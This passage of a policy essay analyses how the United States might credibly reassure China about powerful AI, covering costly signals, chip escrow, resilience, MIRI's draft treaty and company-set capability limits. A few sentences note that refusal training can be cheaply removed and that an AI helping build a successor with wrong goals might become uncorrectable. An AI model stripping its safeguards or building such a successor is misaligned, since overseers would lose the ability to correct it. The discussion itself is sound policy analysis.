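It also makes sense to ask the government for promises, even though companies are building the AI, because the armed forces buy AI from these companies and foreigners may think the ties are closer than they are. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked its abilities to American state power, although DeepMind is based in London.

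### Why a rival might not believe it

The commitment problem, which makes a rising state's promises hard to trust, is especially bad here. Patell and Guest split it into two difficulties.

One difficulty in reassuring rivals is the power shift problem. A punishment that would deter America today may be trivial once it has powerful AI. Trade sanctions hurt a country that needs foreign goods and customers, but they would hurt much less if AI had multiplied its economy several times over. America's behaviour now, while other countries can constrain it, is also weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't.

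The other is the type shift problem, which is that a government's aims can change. A president who sincerely means to leave China alone may lose the next election, or may find dominance more tempting as it comes within reach. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, as part of a deal in which Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Twenty years later, under a different president, Russia seized Crimea.

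### Four kinds of costly signal

Governments can easily misstate their intentions, so they try to prove them through costly actions. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of four kinds of cost.

A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word. The usual example is a public promise, since a leader who breaks one loses face at home and abroad. A government pays a sunk cost immediately and never gets it back, such as the expense of mobilising troops in a crisis. It pays instalment costs in the future, whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad.

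With a reducible cost, a government pays at the start but can recover some of the money by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters work this way for a government that threatens war, because they save lives and money only if war comes. A government that wanted to signal restraint could pay a deposit that it would get back only if it left its rivals alone.

### Why some signals fail

Patell and Guest built a simple game for each kind of signal. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. State B can attack first, but it doesn't know whether A is peaceful or aggressive. The models use letters for the payoffs, but suppose, for illustration, that an early war gives each side -10. If A gains its advantage and tramples B, B gets -50, while A gets 100 if it is aggressive and 0 if it is peaceful. If A gains its advantage and leaves B alone, both get 0.

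Suppose B will hold off only if A first spends 30 on a gesture, which is a sunk cost. An aggressive A would do so, because it could then take advantage of B and finish with 100 − 30 = 70, compared with −10 from a war. A peaceful A would finish with −30, so it would prefer war, which also leaves it with −10. A peaceful A would therefore spend at most 10 to avoid war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 110. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a peaceful one, so B can't use the gesture to tell them apart. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

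Tying hands can work because A incurs a penalty only if it breaks its promise. The penalty must be at least as large as the gain from trampling B. If an aggressive A would gain 100 by trampling B, a penalty of 30 still leaves it 70 ahead, so the promise doesn't reassure B. A penalty of 120 would leave it 20 worse off, so even an aggressive government keeps its word. B still can't tell which kind of government it faces, since both kinds would make the promise to avoid a war, but it doesn't need to know if the penalty is large enough. A deposit works under the same condition.

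In practice, the harm from a damaged reputation is unlikely to be anywhere near 100. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the voters benefited. Other governments usually punish a liar by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need their cooperation.

B is more likely to attack if A's aims might change. Suppose the penalty would restrain A's present government, but B thinks a later one might want dominance so badly that no penalty would stop it. If B would lose 10 by attacking now and 50 if A dominated it, B attacks when it thinks the chance of such a change is above 20%.

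### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest don't think any of their near-term measures would be enough alone, so they suggest combining several. Regular talks with China take little effort, so they would be weak evidence of American intentions, but they would give Chinese officials a chance to notice if American aims changed. Presidents could appoint people with a record of caution to the posts that oversee secret weapons programmes.

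Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and train their models to refuse to help violate that sovereignty. The government could require audits and a public process before anyone removed these rules. These measures would make an attack slower and more embarrassing to prepare, but not impossible. Developers still can't make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training. Special hardware might one day stop chips from running AI with certain dangerous abilities, but it could take several years to develop.

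Congress could also pass a law requiring the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state, which would give opponents of a first strike a chance to object. Presidents have ordered limited attacks without congressional approval, including the air strikes on Libya in 2011 and on Iran in 2025. The law's wording would matter a great deal, because some definitions of armed conflict might not cover an attack by AI systems. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

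Patell and Guest would also limit the president's power to keep covert operations secret from most of Congress, and the Pentagon's power to keep its most secret weapons programmes from most of Congress. They acknowledge that strict new rules for AI-designed weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that America was about to acquire them, but they think the benefits probably outweigh that risk.

These measures would require the United States to give up some secrecy and some of the president's freedom to act. That is a small sacrifice, but for that reason it is also weak evidence of good intentions. Chinese officials will remember that Israel attacked Iran in 2025 two days before the next round of nuclear talks, and that the United States then joined in.

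### Removing the option to attack

A rival would be much more confident if America were unable to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, America might build only AI that was incapable of designing superweapons, or that refused to design them no matter who asked.

America would find it hard to prove that it had done so. Chinese inspectors would have to check every powerful system they knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. AI built for ordinary science might still invent something that soldiers could use without further help from AI. A safe system might help to build an unsafe successor. Engineers could try to make each generation refuse to build a successor that lacked the same guarantee, but if they got the goals wrong, those goals might be impossible to correct.

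Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative mechanisms. In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable that America would forfeit if it broke its promise. If repayment were due on a fixed date, an aggressor could wait until then to attack, so they suggest keeping American AI chips in a country that America doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if America attacked.

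The deposit would have to be enormous, since a sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. America might also take the chips back by force during its attack. The host could destroy them first, but only if it noticed in time. Iran's strikes in the Gulf suggest that a country with no part in the arrangement might also destroy the chips.

Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. To be reassured, a rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction, that America had few ordinary weapons left, and that American generals could not trigger the shields with a fake attack. A missile that shut itself down inside a particular country's borders would be easier to build, because a machine can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

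Automatic degradation would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide. If sensors detected an American first strike, a switch might cut the power to America's military data centres. The closest precedent is the "snapback" rule that accompanied the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. It would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When European governments used it in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so the automatic penalty still depended on governments to enforce it. A physical switch would avoid that problem, but a false alarm could leave a country defenceless.

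Such limits on American sovereignty would reassure a rival most, but Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they aren't sure it should.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival is certain America will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring the rival is very hard if it is also confident that America wants to trample it, but much easier if it has doubts, as it probably would.

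In the example, B attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled. Suppose Chinese leaders, in B's position, think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that America would get it if so, and an 80% chance that America would then trample China. Multiplying these gives a 24% chance of being trampled, so they attack. If measures of restraint lower the 80% to 60%, the overall chance falls to 18% and they do not attack. If they had been certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that America would get it, the measures would have had to lower the 80% to 20% to prevent an attack.

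A rival may also expect to catch up after a few years, in which case America's promise needs to last only until then.

This is a good argument for taking modest measures seriously. But doubts about what AI can do may fade as it improves. If Chinese leaders raised the 50% in the example to 70%, the total would rise back to about 25%, even with the reassurance. America would then need stronger measures, which take the longest to develop.

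### Making an attack pointless

Frelinger and Mueller rely less on trust. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy for RAND draws on the ways the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

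Mazarr, also at RAND, has a similar plan called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities, watch China's progress closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. It would also prepare society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents by protecting essential services and practising how to keep working when systems fail. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that would give a country total dominance.

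Resilience instead lowers the chance that a rival's attack would work. Suppose B sees a 30% chance of being trampled, which is an expected loss of 15 (0.3 × 50). It would rather lose 10 in a war that was sure to prevent this. But if the attack had only a 60% chance of working, B would lose 10 in the war and still have a 40% chance of facing the expected loss of 15, which adds 6. B's expected loss from attacking would then be 16, so it would do better to wait.

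Protecting American data centres would not make China less afraid, because it would not assure China that its own nuclear weapons could survive whatever America develops with AI. China might look for more destructive ways to attack, or strike early while America is still building its defences. Resilience therefore reassures both sides only if both have it, and a leading state that wants peace should want its rival's missile submarines to stay hidden.

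The main drawbacks for the leading state are expense and lost efficiency, as with the Emirates' plan to spread out their AI campus, but the state can keep its lead without handing anything over. A rival only has to believe that its attack would fail, not trust a promise, and it can partly judge that by seeing how widely the data centres are spread. Hiding the data centres may undo some of the benefit, because a rival that can't find a project can't tell what it is for.

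### A treaty to halt development

The most direct remedy for states' fear of superintelligence is an agreement that nobody will build it. In November 2025, MIRI, the institute that campaigns for a halt, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs and research likely to lead to superintelligence. People could still use existing AI.

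The draft bans any training run that uses more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s where inspectors could monitor it. If each H100 did about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take around five years to reach the training limit. Anyone trying to break the limit sooner would need many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

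The draft prefers diplomacy and sanctions, but if those failed, it would let members sabotage or destroy dangerous AI facilities, even in countries that had not signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had made the same point more bluntly in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. That makes sense if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, since some people would survive most wars. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% would find it much harder to accept.

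Enforcing the treaty could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that threatening to attack a rival's AI is destabilising, partly because nobody can tell when the danger point has arrived. He was writing about MAIM, but the objection also applies to a treaty backed by air strikes. It applies less strongly, because inspectors usually know more than spies, and a limit on calculations is clearer than a judgement about who is seeking dominance. But if a government expelled the inspectors, its rivals would be back to guessing, as they have been with Iran's uranium.

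Threats of force are also believable mainly against weaker countries. America and China could together threaten a data centre in a small state, but neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. If one cheated, the treaty would give the other a better legal argument for attacking but would not make an attack safer. The two would stay in the treaty only if each thought the other was complying and that a race would be worse.

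A treaty would require the leading state to give up its lead, and with it much of the economic growth and medical progress that better AI might bring. That sacrifice would also make the treaty easier for a rival to believe, because inspectors can count chips and visit closed data centres but can't verify a president's intentions. The main weakness is that better algorithms might let a dangerous project run on a few hidden chips. MIRI accepts that technical progress could undermine its draft treaty, and that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

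In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in America alone would probably not be enough. If China insisted on racing, he would have America resume research but go as slowly as it could without losing.

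A pause would shrink the American lead that frightens China, so it is more convincing than an expensive gesture, which an aggressor would willingly make. Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Chinese leaders could reasonably take his position as a reason to doubt American restraint.

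### Limits that companies set for themselves

AI companies have begun to suggest limits of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

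They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called this measure an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It covers only the first stage of training, so a company that had reached its limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

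OpenAI's proposal mentions rival states but gives them little to rely on. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries increasingly see the most capable AI as vital to their security, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A Chinese government that feared American superintelligence would want to know all of this. Kaplan's reply deals mainly with how laboratories should measure their own models, which would not settle a dispute between governments.

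Company limits could still reduce the danger of war if they kept American AI well short of a decisive advantage. But the United States would lose part of its lead unless Chinese companies accepted the limits too. OpenAI said its own pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

China would be more likely to trust the limits if its experts could test American models on text the companies had never seen and confirm that there were no secret models. It would also need some assurance from the US government, because a company's promise does not bind the government, which might take over the technology in a crisis.
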